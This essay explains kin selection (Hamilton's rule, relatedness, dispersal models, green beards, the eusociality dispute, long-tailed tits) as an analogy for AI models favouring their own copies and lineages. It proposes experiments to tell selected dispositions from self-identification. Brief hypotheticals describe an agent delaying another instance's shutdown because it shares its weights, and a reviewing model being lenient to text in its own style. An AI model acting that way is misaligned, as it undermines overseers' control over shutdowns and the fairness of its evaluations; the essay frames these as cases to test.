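# Kin selection as an analogy for AI concern with copies and lineages

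## Copies, lineages and the puzzle of help between relatives

Kin selection is natural selection on a trait through its effects on relatives, who tend to carry the same trait. Biologists use it to explain why many animals help others in ways that reduce their own chances of surviving or reproducing, a puzzle Charles Darwin had already noticed. The explanation works even for animals that cannot tell who their relatives are. AI models also have relatives of a sort, because developers run many copies of one model at the same time and use old models to build new ones.

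### Why help is a puzzle

Natural selection works on differences that offspring inherit. If fast hares leave more descendants than slow ones, and their young inherit their speed, hares get faster over the generations. The fitness of an individual or type is the number of descendants it is expected to leave.

A worker honey bee seems to break the pattern, because she gathers pollen for her mother's larvae and has no offspring of her own (Rubin 2024, *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*). A less extreme case is the alarm call of Belding's ground squirrel, which lives in mountain meadows in the American West. For *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls*, Sherman (1977) and his team watched marked squirrels in California over three summers and saw squirrels and a predatory mammal together 102 times. Predators stalked or chased 14 of 107 calling animals (13%) and 8 of 168 silent ones (5%).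 The counts are small, but they are evidence against the idea that calling protects the caller by deterring the predator.

It is puzzling that any squirrels still call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains the puzzle using vervet monkeys, which also give alarm calls. A monkey that keeps quiet hears the others' warnings without drawing attention to itself. Other things being equal, it leaves more descendants than a caller does, and they inherit its tendency to keep quiet, so calling should die out.

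Biologists call such behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another individual's, whatever the motive. The definition can therefore apply even to plants. One of Rubin's examples is a hybrid of two cotton species that inherits a gene variant from each parent. The combination stunts the hybrid so badly that it has no offspring, and its poor growth leaves room for members of the parent species.

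Benefit to the group is a weak explanation for alarm calls because, as biologists argued in the 1960s, silent monkeys do better than callers inside every troop, including the troops that thrive. A troop with many callers does lose fewer members and outlast a troop with few, and Darwin had a similar thought about self-sacrifice in human tribes. But one silent mutant is enough to start the decline of calling within a troop, and monkeys reproduce much faster than troops do.

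### Hamilton's answer

The English biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a different answer in a pair of papers. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) pointed out that the mathematical models of the day left almost no room for traits that put their bearers at a disadvantage. The exception was parental care, which nobody found mysterious because each of a parent's young has an even chance of carrying any given gene of the parent's. Hamilton thought parenthood was special here only because the relationship is so close. A full sibling is just as likely as a son or daughter to carry a copy of the gene. A gene that leads its bearer to help siblings can therefore spread, even though the bearer loses by it, because the help goes disproportionately to other bearers.

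Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours help when the recipient's gain, multiplied by the relatedness between the two, exceeds the helper's loss. For full siblings the gain must be more than twice the loss, for half-siblings more than four times, and for first cousins more than eight times. Members of a clone share all their genes, so any gain larger than the loss is enough.

In 1964 Hamilton calculated relatedness from the family tree. In the 1970s he adopted a more general definition, in which relatedness is how much more likely the recipient is than a random competitor to carry the helper's heritable trait. This definition, unlike the first, applies to things without family trees. Common descent is the usual reason for high relatedness, but there can be others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gene that makes animals generous also draws them to a particular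 feeding ground, so generous animals would meet and feed one another whether or not they were cousins.

Hamilton defined an individual's inclusive fitness as its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness. Inclusive fitness is a measure and kin selection is a process, but people often use the terms interchangeably, and Rubin traces a good deal of confusion to this habit.

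This reasoning does not require the helper to know anything. Hamilton wrote only that animals "will seem to value" their neighbours' fitness according to relationship. In populations he called viscous, animals stay near their birthplace, which biologists now call limited dispersal, so an animal that helps its neighbours mostly helps kin. Among Sherman's squirrels, females fit this pattern better than males. One-year-old females lived on average 38 metres from the burrow where they were born, and their brothers 224 metres away. Females also give most of the alarm calls.

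### What a model's relatives are

A modern AI model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights hold what the model has learned, and a developer can save them in a file.

Training sets the weights step by step. A program feeds the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the error smaller, moves every weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next example. This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers use it first for pre-training, in which the model goes through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*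 (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and gradient descent changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Suppose ten processes running the same model write a piece of software together, and the software passes its test. The reward could strengthen what all ten did, or only what the process that fixed the last bug did. The developer decides this by choosing a rule for credit assignment.

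Developers save versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training. They test these checkpoints, keep some and discard others. How closely this resembles natural selection is a separate question.

An instance is one running process of a model, such as a single conversation. An agent is an instance, or a series of them, that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. A model's lineage is the model and everything derived from it. Members of the lineage resemble the model to very different degrees.

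| Member of the lineage | How it comes about | What it has in common with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | Someone duplicates the weights file or starts another instance from it | Every weight |
| Fine-tuned version | A developer trains a copy further, for instance on medical images | Weights that started out identical and have drifted |
| Distilled model | A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger one | Ways of answering; perhaps not a single weight |
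| Successor | A developer builds a newer model with the help of the older one's weights or outputs | Anything from most of its weights to a small part of its training data |

A newer model that took nothing from the older one except the brand name would be a successor in the commercial sense only.

The word "instance" is ambiguous when applied to an AI. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, asks what people recognise when they find a piece of text typical of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The paper distinguishes several things the name "Claude" might refer to: the abstract model, a particular execution of it on a computer, a conversation, and the larger system around the conversation, which includes memory and tools and may send successive messages to different models. Philosophers have not agreed on which of these, if any, is "the AI". Loi also cites work by Douglas and colleagues that lists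 six coherent ways of drawing the boundary, from the weights to the whole lineage.

Biologists can use kin selection to work out whether a gene for helping will spread without deciding whether identical twins are in some deep sense one person. They ask who loses by helping, who benefits, and how likely the recipient is to carry the gene too. The corresponding questions about two instances of a model have answers even if there is no answer to what the AI "really is".

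### The process, the disposition and the belief

Three different claims are easy to confuse and need separate evidence: that a process favours models that help their copies, that a particular model is inclined to help its copies, and that this model cares about its copies because it sees them as itself.

The process is whatever makes a trait more common. Among squirrels it is natural selection, and for a model it is some combination of training, choice among checkpoints, and users adopting one model and dropping another. The disposition is what the individual tends to do as a result. A lineage-favouring disposition is a tendency to act in ways that benefit members of one's own lineage, whatever the reason. The belief, if there is one, is how the individual represents the one it helps.

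The cotton plant has no beliefs, so a selection process can produce help without them. With AI models, people are at least as likely to make the reverse mistake and infer kin selection from a disposition to help. Human writing is full of loyalty to family, and a model trained on it might imitate that loyalty towards something described as its sibling, even if no process had ever favoured help to siblings. A developer might also instruct a model to protect its copies. In both cases the disposition would be real, but it would not be evidence of kin selection. A model may also write "that other instance is me" and then do nothing for it.

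### Three ways of helping relatives

Animals whose neighbours are mostly kin can help whoever is near, without having to tell relatives from non-relatives. Rabbits thump the ground when they sense danger, and Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, thought the average relationship within a warren was "probably quite sufficient" to account for the habit.

Suppose a company sets fifty instances of one model to work on the same software, and the model has picked up a habit of leaving clear notes for whoever works on a file next. Every reader is a copy, so the whole benefit stays in the lineage. If the company moves one of these instances to a project where the other agents come from rival companies, that instance will write the same notes for them. Judged by its effects, the habit is lineage-favouring in the original setting. The same is true of the rabbit's thumping,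 which would help strangers just as much if they moved in.

Help can also depend on a cue that goes together with kinship in the animal's usual surroundings. Biologists call it kin discrimination when an animal treats relatives differently from non-relatives, whatever cue it uses. Herring gulls, for example, nest on the ground in crowded colonies. Hamilton relates that when the ethologist Niko Tinbergen put strange chicks among their broods, the gulls accepted them for the first two or three days after hatching but drove them away by the end of the first week. By then the gulls' own chicks have begun to move about, and the gulls are more likely to feed a neighbour's chick by mistake. Cues can also mislead. Many birds feed whatever is in their nest, and cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

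An AI model could rely on a cue in much the same way. Suppose a model reviews drafts during training, and most of the good drafts come from its own copies. It might become more lenient towards text with a certain rhythm and vocabulary, which happen to be its own. Loi notes that a human parodist or another company's model can write in a recognisably Claude-like manner. A rival that imitated the reviewing model's style would get the same leniency.

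The remaining way is explicit identification, in which an individual represents another as kin, as a copy, or as itself, and helps it for that reason. Humans are the clear case among animals. Suppose a woman learns from a letter that a man she has never met is her half-brother, and she sends him money because of it. He never lived near her and may look nothing like her, so she is acting on the knowledge alone.

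The AI counterpart would be an agent that reads in a log that a process due for shutdown runs the same weights as it does, concludes that the process is "another instance of me", and delays the shutdown for that reason. If the agent would have delayed the shutdown of any process halfway through a useful job, its remark about another instance doesn't explain the delay. One can test this by changing only the model named in the log to a rival's and checking whether the agent still delays the shutdown.

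### The question in a form that one can test

Could training or competition among AI models dispose a model to favour its lineage, even if it never thinks "this is me" or "this is my kin"?

Researchers could test this with many slightly different versions of one model, whose instances would work in groups on tasks where an instance can give up some of its own score to raise a partner's score by more. They would tell the instances nothing about their partners and remove any clues to which version a partner is. In half of the trials, they would fill each group with instances of a single version, and in the other half they would mix the versions at random. They would then keep the versions with the highest average scores, make new variants of them, and repeat. If help became common in the uniform groups and stayed rare in the mixed ones, selection would have produced it without the instances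 identifying their copies.

A variant of the test would train a single model by reinforcement learning instead of choosing among versions, and the result may then depend heavily on credit assignment. In either variant, the experimenter can afterwards tell the instances who their partners are, truthfully in some trials and falsely in others. If the instances help according to the label even when it is false, then identification, or at least a response to the words, also plays a part. If the label makes no difference to whom they help, the model is closer to the rabbit than to the woman with the letter.

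## The mathematics of kin selection

In the experiment on AI models described above, a version that helps would meet only the same version in the uniform groups and a random mixture of versions in the mixed ones. Most animal populations lie between these extremes. Relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, measures where they lie, and the rule can be derived simply by keeping track of who receives help.

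### Deriving Hamilton's rule

The easiest population to work with is haploid, meaning that each individual carries one copy of each gene. It reproduces asexually, so offspring have the same type as their parent. A fraction p of the individuals are helpers, and the rest never help. Each individual has one partner. A helper gives up c offspring and gives its partner b extra offspring, whatever the partner's type. An individual that neither gives nor receives help has one offspring on average.

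Partners may be alike more often than chance would make them. Suppose that a share r of individuals have a partner of their own type, for instance because the two are members of one clone, and that everyone else has a partner drawn at random from the population. A helper can get a helper as its partner in either way, so its total chance is r + (1 − r)p. A non-helper can get one only by random draw, with a chance of (1 − r)p. The average fitness of each type is then:

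Helpers: 1 − c + b[r + (1 − r)p]

Others: 1 + b(1 − r)p

Helpers and non-helpers receive the same amount of help by random draw, b(1 − r)p, so this term cancels when we subtract the non-helpers' fitness from the helpers', leaving rb − c. Helpers leave more offspring than non-helpers if rb exceeds c, which is Hamilton's rule.

It takes one more step to find out how fast helping spreads. Each helper adds b offspring to the population and removes c, so mean fitness is 1 + p(b − c). The helpers' share of the next generation is p times their own fitness, divided by this mean. Their fitness exceeds the mean by (1 − p)(rb − c), because they make up a fraction p of the population over which one takes the mean. The change in p, written Δp, is therefore:

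Δp = p(1 − p)(rb − c) / [1 + p(b − c)]

As long as both types are present, p(1 − p) is positive, so helpers become more common exactly when rb > c. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when either type is rare, so selection is slow both when helping first appears and when almost every individual helps.

Suppose that r = 0.5, b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.1.

| | Helpers | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the partner is a helper | 0.55 | 0.05 |
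| Fitness without any help | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of helping | −1 | 0 |
| Average help received (3 × the chance) | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| Average fitness | 1.65 | 1.15 |

In a population of 1,000, the 100 helpers have 165 offspring and the 900 others have 1,035. Helpers rise from 10% of the parents to 13.75% of the offspring. The formula gives the same rise, 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.0375.

If partners were random (r = 0), helpers would have a fitness of 0.3 and the others 1.3, and the helpers' share would fall from 10% to 2.5% in one generation. The population would still grow by a fifth, as it does with r = 0.5, because helpers create the same number of extra offspring in both cases and r only determines who has them. The helpers' share would stay constant at r = 1/3.

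This derivation does not involve recognition, since the helpers help every partner they have. Neither does Hamilton's more elaborate published model, which covers species with two copies of each gene and many kinds of relative.

The derivation takes r as given and covers only one generation. Projecting the result forward also requires knowing how the next generation will pair up.

### Counting by helper instead of by recipient

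The table credits each individual with the offspring it has, including those it owes to its partner. Hamilton called this "neighbour modulated" fitness and found the formulas unwieldy once individuals had several kinds of relative, so he instead credited every effect to the individual that caused it. To calculate an individual's inclusive fitness, one therefore removes the effects of others' help or harm from its own number of offspring, then adds its weighted effects on others.

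In the example, a helper loses 1 and gives its partner 3, which counts as 1.5 after weighting, so the net effect on its inclusive fitness is 0.5. The remaining 1.5 goes to helpers and others in the proportions already present in the population. Hamilton called this the diluting effect, because it enlarges the population without changing its composition. Without any help, 100 of the 1,000 offspring would have been helpers. The 100 helpers add 50 through their inclusive fitness, and a tenth of the 150 from the diluting effect are also helpers, which gives 165, the same count as before.

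Leaving out the subtraction counts some offspring twice, once for the parent that had them and once for the helper that made them possible. Some biologists nevertheless argue that textbooks should adopt a measure called folk inclusive fitness, which leaves these offspring in. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) object that the measure does not predict the direction of selection by itself. They argue that when a model based on it gets the right answer, two errors have cancelled out.

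Hamilton's model also covers harm. Taking something from a relative increases an individual's inclusive fitness if its own gain exceeds r times the relative's loss. Full siblings in the model would therefore take from one another whenever the taker gained more than half of what the other lost. A gift that adds exactly as much to the recipient's fitness as it takes from the giver's never spreads, although selection is neutral toward it between members of a clone.

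Genes for helping relatives also spread slowly. Hamilton calculated that a gene that gives an advantage to its bearer's siblings spreads exactly half as fast as a gene that gives the bearer the same advantage.

He acknowledged that his model assumes organisms reproduce once and die, selection is slow, and an act has the same effect whoever receives it. The model also doesn't cover new mutations, because the first carrier's siblings may not carry the mutation, depending on when it arose in the parent. He thought this was only a slight barrier, which a mutation would overcome before it had recurred many times.

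### Relatedness as a comparison

In the worked case, a helper has a 0.55 chance of being paired with a helper, and a non-helper has a 0.05 chance. The difference, 0.5, is the relatedness r. Relatedness in this sense is a statistical association between an individual's type and its partner's type.

Relatedness differs from the share of DNA that two individuals have in common. Two human strangers share nearly all their DNA, but their relatedness is zero because they share it with everybody else too. Likewise, if 90% of a population are helpers and individuals are paired at random, a helper's partner is a helper nine times out of ten. This gives helpers no advantage, because non-helpers are just as likely to be paired with a helper.

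In statistical terms, r is a regression coefficient. Each individual has a score x, which is 1 if it is a helper and 0 if it isn't, and its partner has a score y defined the same way. Then r is the covariance of x and y, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together, divided by the variance of x, which measures how much individuals differ. In a haploid population the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the helpers' share. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, uses this to write the result as mean fitness times Δp equals (rb − c) times the variance.

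Relatedness can also be defined as (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄), where Q is the similarity of two individuals who interact and Q̄ is the average similarity in the population. The same Q can give different values of relatedness depending on Q̄. If interacting pairs are alike 90% of the time and random pairs 80% of the time, relatedness is 0.5. If random pairs are also alike 90% of the time, it is zero.

The relatedness of two individuals can therefore change even if neither of them does. Suppose every lizard on an island belongs to one clone. As long as the lizards compete only with each other, any two of them are unrelated in the sense that matters for selection. If the island joins the mainland and they start competing with mainland lizards, their relatedness rises towards 1. The question of who competes with whom also arises for copies of an AI model with identical weights.

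### Neighbours as kin and as competitors

Limited dispersal is the simplest way to get a positive r without kin recognition. Hamilton expected to find helpful traits mostly in species whose members move least, and unrestrained competition mostly in species that mix most freely. But he also noticed that if each local group has a fixed amount of food or space to turn into offspring, relatives compete with one another, which slows selection.

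Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how much this complication matters. His model has infinitely many patches, each with room for N breeding females. In the asexual version, every female has many daughters identical to herself and then dies. Each daughter stays on her home patch with probability s and otherwise leaves for a distant patch where she has no relatives. All the young on a patch, natives and immigrants, then compete for its N places. Before breeding, a helper can provide a total benefit b at a cost c to herself, and the N females on her patch, herself included, share the benefit equally. Selection is weak, so b and c are small compared with the number of young a female normally has.

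The relatedness R between two young born on the same patch follows from a short argument. With probability 1/N they have the same mother and are identical. Otherwise they have different mothers, and both mothers were themselves born on that patch with probability s². In that case the mothers' relatedness is again R, because the population has settled down and R is the same in every generation. Hence:

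R = 1/N + [(N − 1)/N] s²R

Solving for R gives 1 / [N − (N − 1)s²]. With five females to a patch, R is 0.2 if all the young leave, since each female produces a fifth of the patch's young. It is 0.25 if half stay and 0.57 if nine in ten stay, so limited dispersal raises relatedness, as Hamilton thought.

Now let b = 3 and c = 1, in some small unit. If nine in ten stay, helping declines even though R times b is 1.7, well above c.

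To see why, consider one extra daughter born to a neighbour because of the help. The helper's indirect gain is her relatedness to that daughter, s²R, or 0.81 × 0.57 = 0.46. The factor s² is there because the helper and the neighbour can be related only if both were born on the patch. But the patch has only five places. The extra daughter stays at home with probability 0.9 and takes a place that another young female would have had. That female is a native with probability 0.9, and natives have an average relatedness of 0.57 to the helper. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.57 = 0.46, which equals the gain.

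The two amounts are equal for any number of females and any rate of dispersal, because both are s²R, so the benefits to neighbours cancel out. Only the helper's effect on her own number of daughters remains. She gets back a fifth of the benefit, 0.6, and gives up 1, so she ends up with fewer daughters. In general, helping spreads only if b/N exceeds c, so the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed what she gives up. The condition would be the same if all her neighbours were unrelated to her.

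Taylor obtained the same condition for sexual species, including those, such as ants and bees, in which males develop from unfertilised eggs. He took up the problem because of a computer simulation by David Wilson and two colleagues, in which females on a grid helped their neighbours and the same balance appeared at every rate of dispersal.

The result looks less strange if one measures relatedness relative to the young that are displaced. The young on a patch have an average relatedness of 0.57 to the helper, and the young they displace have an average of 0.46. With these numbers, the formula with Q and Q̄ gives 0.11 / 0.54, or 0.2, which is 1/N. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still gives the right condition for altruism if one measures relatedness relative to the local competitive neighbourhood.

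### What upsets the balance

Taylor, in *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, calls the two opposing quantities genetic closeness and competitive closeness. Genetic closeness is the extent to which a neighbour's genes are identical to the actor's, and competitive closeness is the extent to which the neighbour's genes will compete in the next generation with genes identical to the actor's. The paper extends the cancellation from patches to individuals spread evenly over space, such as plants that each occupy one point on a grid and drop their seeds nearby. Neighbouring plants in this model should therefore compete as strongly as if they were unrelated.

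The balance holds only if the environment has no room for extra offspring. Taylor, using Hamilton's term, calls a place "elastic" if it can hold more breeders when more young are born there. In an elastic place the extra young push out fewer relatives, and selection favours helping. But no place can expand indefinitely, so a gene for helping would have to keep reaching new places with room to grow to keep its advantage.

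The timing of help also matters, even where there is no room to grow. Suppose that in the patch model each of the five mothers has ten young, and the young help one another just before they disperse. Help still spreads if b/5 exceeds c, but b is now shared among fifty. A young helper that gives up 1 to create a benefit just above 5 gets back only about 0.1. The trait still spreads because the helper and its identical sisters make up a fifth of the group and so receive a fifth of the benefit. Taylor concludes that help evolves most easily in the crowded phase just before a population mixes.

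Differences between the sexes also disturb the cancellation, but not always in favour of helping. In one of Taylor's examples, plants grow in a row, each plant's ovules stay where they are, and pollen may travel one place to the left or right. Helping a plant two or more places away lowers the helper's inclusive fitness, even if the helper gives up nothing. Helping an adjacent plant raises inclusive fitness if nearly all the pollen travels and lowers it if hardly any does.

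Other modellers have since found that helping can evolve among neighbours if adults survive to breed again, if some breeding sites are empty, or if groups disperse together. Exact cancellation therefore occurs only under narrow conditions. Predicting whether neighbours will help each other requires knowing whom the extra offspring will displace, as well as how closely the neighbours are related.

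### Green beards

A shared feeding ground, as in the earlier example, can bring helpers together without common descent. In principle a single gene could do so too, if it gave its bearers a visible marker, made them notice the marker in others, and made them help whoever has it. Hamilton raised this possibility in the second of his 1964 papers. The name "green beard" comes from Richard Dawkins, who later imagined a gene that gave its bearers a green beard and a tendency to be kind to anyone else with one.

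If partners are random and a tenth of the population carries such a gene, a green-bearded individual has a green-bearded partner one time in ten. With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, it then loses 1 and gains 3, so its average fitness is 1.2, compared with 1 for everyone else. The gene spreads even though the helpers and recipients are not family, and it would spread whenever b is greater than c.

*The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that Hamilton's rule also covers a gene that makes its bearers help only each other, because relatedness (r) can be positive without kinship. Relatedness is 1 at that gene, since everyone who receives help carries it, and zero at every other gene. Selection would therefore favor a mutation elsewhere in the genome that stopped its bearer from helping. Between sisters, relatedness is the same across the rest of the genome as at the gene for helping.

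Cheats are a more immediate problem. Suppose that one individual in a hundred has the green beard but doesn't help. This cheat receives help whenever its partner is a true green beard, so its fitness is 1.3. A true green beard receives just as much help but loses fitness by helping both true green beards and cheats, which brings its fitness down to 1.19. Cheats are always fitter than true green beards by exactly the amount that true green beards lose by helping. As the cheats spread, a growing part of the help goes to them. Once they make up more than two-thirds of the bearded individuals, true green beards do worse even than individuals without beards, and the helping dies out, though the beard may remain.

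A mutation that disables the helping but leaves the marker intact is enough to create a cheat. If the marker and the help come from different genes that lie close together, reshuffling during sexual reproduction can also separate those genes. A green beard is therefore stable only as long as one gene produces all of its effects, and biologists know of only a few natural examples.

Family resemblance is harder to fake in this way, since relatives who live together resemble one another across the whole genome. Limited dispersal also offers some protection against cheats, because a cheat's neighbours soon become mostly cheats too. In computer simulations where individuals reproduce and interact locally, help that depends on an arbitrary inherited marker can persist even though the marker and the behaviour evolve separately.

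### How general is the rule?

Whether Hamilton's rule holds on Taylor's patches depends on what b and c stand for. If b is 3 and c is 1, as in the example, and r is 0.57, the rule fails. It predicts that helping will spread, because rb is larger than c, but helping declines. If b and c are the final effects on who gets a breeding place, including the places that relatives lose, the rule is correct. Much of a long and bitter dispute among biologists is about which definition to use.

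The dispute became public with *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010). In eusocial species, such as ants and honey bees, some adults reproduce little or not at all and raise the young of others. Edward O. Wilson had once been a leading advocate of Hamilton's theory.

Among ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4, against 1/2 between mother and daughter. Hamilton had suggested that this was why sterile workers evolved so often in this group. Nowak and colleagues pointed out that by the 1990s biologists knew of eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats without this system, besides the termites, and the statistical association had disappeared. Moreover, none of the roughly 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their near relatives is eusocial, although all of them have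 the system. They proposed that the decisive factor was a defensible nest close to food, and that high relatedness within colonies was a consequence of eusociality, though they allowed that grouping by family can speed up the spread of genes for eusociality.

They argued mathematically that inclusive fitness requires strong assumptions. Effects must be additive and occur between pairs, selection must be weak, and the population must have one of certain structures. They wrote that in many models cooperation succeeds when "something" is larger than c/b, and that this something is usually not relatedness. Taylor's patch model is an example, with 1/N as the something. They therefore wrote in a heading that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". They conceded that wherever inclusive fitness does apply, it gives exactly the same answer as ordinary calculations of natural selection, and they took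 this as a reason to do without it.

Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Nature* with *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, which had 137 signatories. They denied that inclusive fitness theory needs any of the assumptions on the list. They argued that it is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection, because it only divides selection into a part that acts through an individual's own offspring and a part that acts through the individual's effects on others. But they granted that researchers make limiting assumptions when they model particular cases, and that the unusual sex determination of ants and bees may have had little to do with the origin of eusociality.

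They also pointed out that in studies of how parents divide their investment between sons and daughters, the theory had explained up to 96% of the variation between species and 66% of the variation within them, compared with an average of 5.4% for all studies in ecology and evolution. These are upper figures from one favourable field. They are good evidence that the theory is useful, but cannot show whether the rule is always true.

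The claim that Hamilton's rule is fully general rests on a particular way of defining b and c. In its simplest form, George Price's 1970 equation sets mean fitness times Δp equal to the covariance between individuals' fitness and their carrying of the gene. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* describes how to derive the rule from this equation. One fits a straight-line formula to everyone's fitness, in which b is the coefficient for the partners' genes and c is the coefficient for the individual's own gene, with its sign reversed. Putting this formula into Price's equation makes the covariance equal to (rb − c) times the variance in carrying the gene. The result holds for any population because it follows from the algebra of best-fitting lines.

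This generality has a drawback when effects do not add up. Suppose that c = 1, b = 1 and r = 0.5, and that an individual gets an extra 0.8 if both it and its partner help, as when two animals together can bring down prey that neither could catch alone. Van Veelen gives the correct condition for such cases, known as Queller's rule. It adds the extra benefit, multiplied by r + (1 − r)p, to the left-hand side of Hamilton's rule, where p is the proportion of helpers in the population. With these numbers, helping spreads only if helpers already make up more than a quarter of the population.

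The straight-line method also gets the direction of change right. At p = 0.1 it gives b = 1.29 and c = 0.71, so rb is 0.65, which is less than c, and helping declines. At p = 0.4 it gives b = 1.37 and c = 0.63, so rb is 0.69, which is greater than c, and helping spreads. The act is the same in both populations. The "cost" c is lower in the second only because helpers are more common there, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a property of the behaviour.

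Some defenders of the theory accept much of this. According to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are strictly non-additive, although the regression version of Hamilton's rule remains general.

The critics also gave some ground, or at least clarified their position, in a 2015 exchange about the eusociality model. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, still maintained that attempts to rebut the 2010 paper relied on "dubious mathematics". But Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, understood them to have meant that if relatedness is high and constant, other factors determine which species become eusocial, and never that relatedness was unimportant. Queller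 and his colleagues thought this obvious from Hamilton's rule, since with r fixed only b and c can make a difference. The same three had reanalysed the 2010 model in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* and concluded that it neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights.

van Veelen offers a way out in which both sides are partly right. The defenders are right that the regression version of Hamilton's rule always gives the correct direction of selection. But so does any other rule one can derive in the same way, including a rule for traits with no social effects at all, which would lump the help a helper receives together with its own cost. Being always correct is therefore no reason to prefer Hamilton's version. The critics are right that in many models its b and c have no stable meaning.

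His general version is a family of rules, one for each way in which fitness may depend on an individual's own genes and its partner's. The right rule is the one whose terms stay constant as the population changes. This is the classical rule when effects are independent and additive, and Queller's rule for effects like the joint hunt. On this view, it makes no sense to test experimentally whether Hamilton's rule holds. Researchers should instead find out how fitness depends on the behaviour and then choose the rule that fits.

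Benjamin Allen, who wrote the 2015 comment with Nowak, welcomed the paper. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025), he sees it as part of an emerging framework for cooperation with non-additive effects.

When effects are additive, the classical rule can be robust. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* describes robots whose evolution violated the usual assumptions of weak selection and simple gene effects, yet the 1964 rule accurately predicted when they would become altruistic. Costs and benefits in that experiment were additive, the case for which van Veelen also recommends the rule.

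## How animals favour relatives they do not identify

Hamilton's rule multiplies the benefit of help by a fraction. In *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976), the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called this a serious defect in the theory. He argued that most languages have no words for fractions and many hunter-gatherers have no numbers beyond three, so he doubted that people could work out that first cousins have a relatedness of 1/8. He thought that explaining how animals do it was an "even greater problem", but did not discuss it.

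Animals can favour relatives without identifying them or calculating relatedness. *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* (Dawkins, 1979) makes the comparison with a snail, which grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without using log tables. In the same way, selection can favour genes that make an animal follow a rule of thumb, such as sharing food with anything that moves in its own nest. If nests usually contain siblings, the food usually goes to siblings. Dawkins thought the rules a spider needs to build a web were probably more sophisticated than any that kin selection requires.

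A small change can make such a rule produce help between siblings. Suppose a bird feeds anything that squawks inside its nest. If a mutation only makes young birds leave home slightly later, some will still be there when the next brood hatches, and they will feed their younger siblings by following the same rule as their parents. Dawkins also gives the example of a lioness with bad teeth, who chews slowly and so leaves more of the kill for the rest of the pride. If the others are close relatives, selection could favour the gene for bad teeth, which would be a gene for altruism by the biologists' definition.

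This answers Sahlins's point about fractions, but it doesn't show which rule any real animal follows. Watching animals rarely settles that, because a bird's siblings are also the birds it grew up with and often its nearest neighbours. Biologists separate relatedness from these other cues by cross-fostering, which means moving newborn animals between nests or litters so that some grow up with unrelated animals and some siblings grow up apart.

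### Long-tailed tits and the family call

Ben Hatchwell and his colleagues have followed a population of long-tailed tits, which are small woodland birds, in the Rivelin Valley on the edge of Sheffield, England, since 1994. All the birds try to breed in spring, but predators such as crows and weasels destroy most of the nests. A pair that loses its nest after early May gives up for the year, and about a quarter of these failed breeders then help another pair feed its chicks. Four out of five helpers are males, and the typical male helps his brother.

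Helpers make a male chick more likely to join the local breeding population. Morinay, Woodward and colleagues (2025) report in *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird*, a review of the thirty years of fieldwork, that his chance is 16% if his parents have no helper, 28% with two helpers and 43% with four. Helping lowers the helpers' own chance of survival, as Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) showed in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* when they tested Hamilton's rule on this population. Only five of the 173 new breeders whose fathers the researchers could identify were the offspring of helpers, which suggests that helpers are rarely feeding chicks they fathered themselves.

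Male tits tend to settle near their birthplace, so a failed breeder that went to the nearest nest would sometimes help kin by accident. Russell and Hatchwell (2001), in *Experimental evidence for kin-biased helping in a cooperatively breeding vertebrate*, tested whether proximity alone explains why the birds help kin. They gave failed breeders a choice between a nest of close relatives and a nest of non-relatives in the same social group. Across the 17 cases, the relatives' nest was on average 244 metres away and the other nest 251 metres away. Virtually all the birds that helped went to their relatives, and birds with no close relatives nearby did not help. The sample is small, but the preference is too one-sided for distance to explain.

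The birds must therefore go by something other than location, and the best candidate is a short contact call that they use around the nest. *Kin discrimination in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Ross and colleagues, 2001) reports that breeding birds responded differently to recorded calls of relatives and non-relatives, even after controlling for where the birds lived. The researchers also cross-fostered chicks, and the survivors that became helpers did not distinguish their true siblings from their foster siblings. *Learned kin recognition cues in a social bird* (Sharp, McGowan and colleagues, 2005) explains this result by showing that chicks learn their calls in the nest from the adults that feed them, so a chick moved to another family learns that family's calls.

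Tits may well remember particular birds, and nothing in these experiments suggests otherwise, but a bird can remember a nest-mate without any idea of what a brother is. If the birds had an independent way to detect genetic kinship, the fostered birds should have preferred their true siblings.

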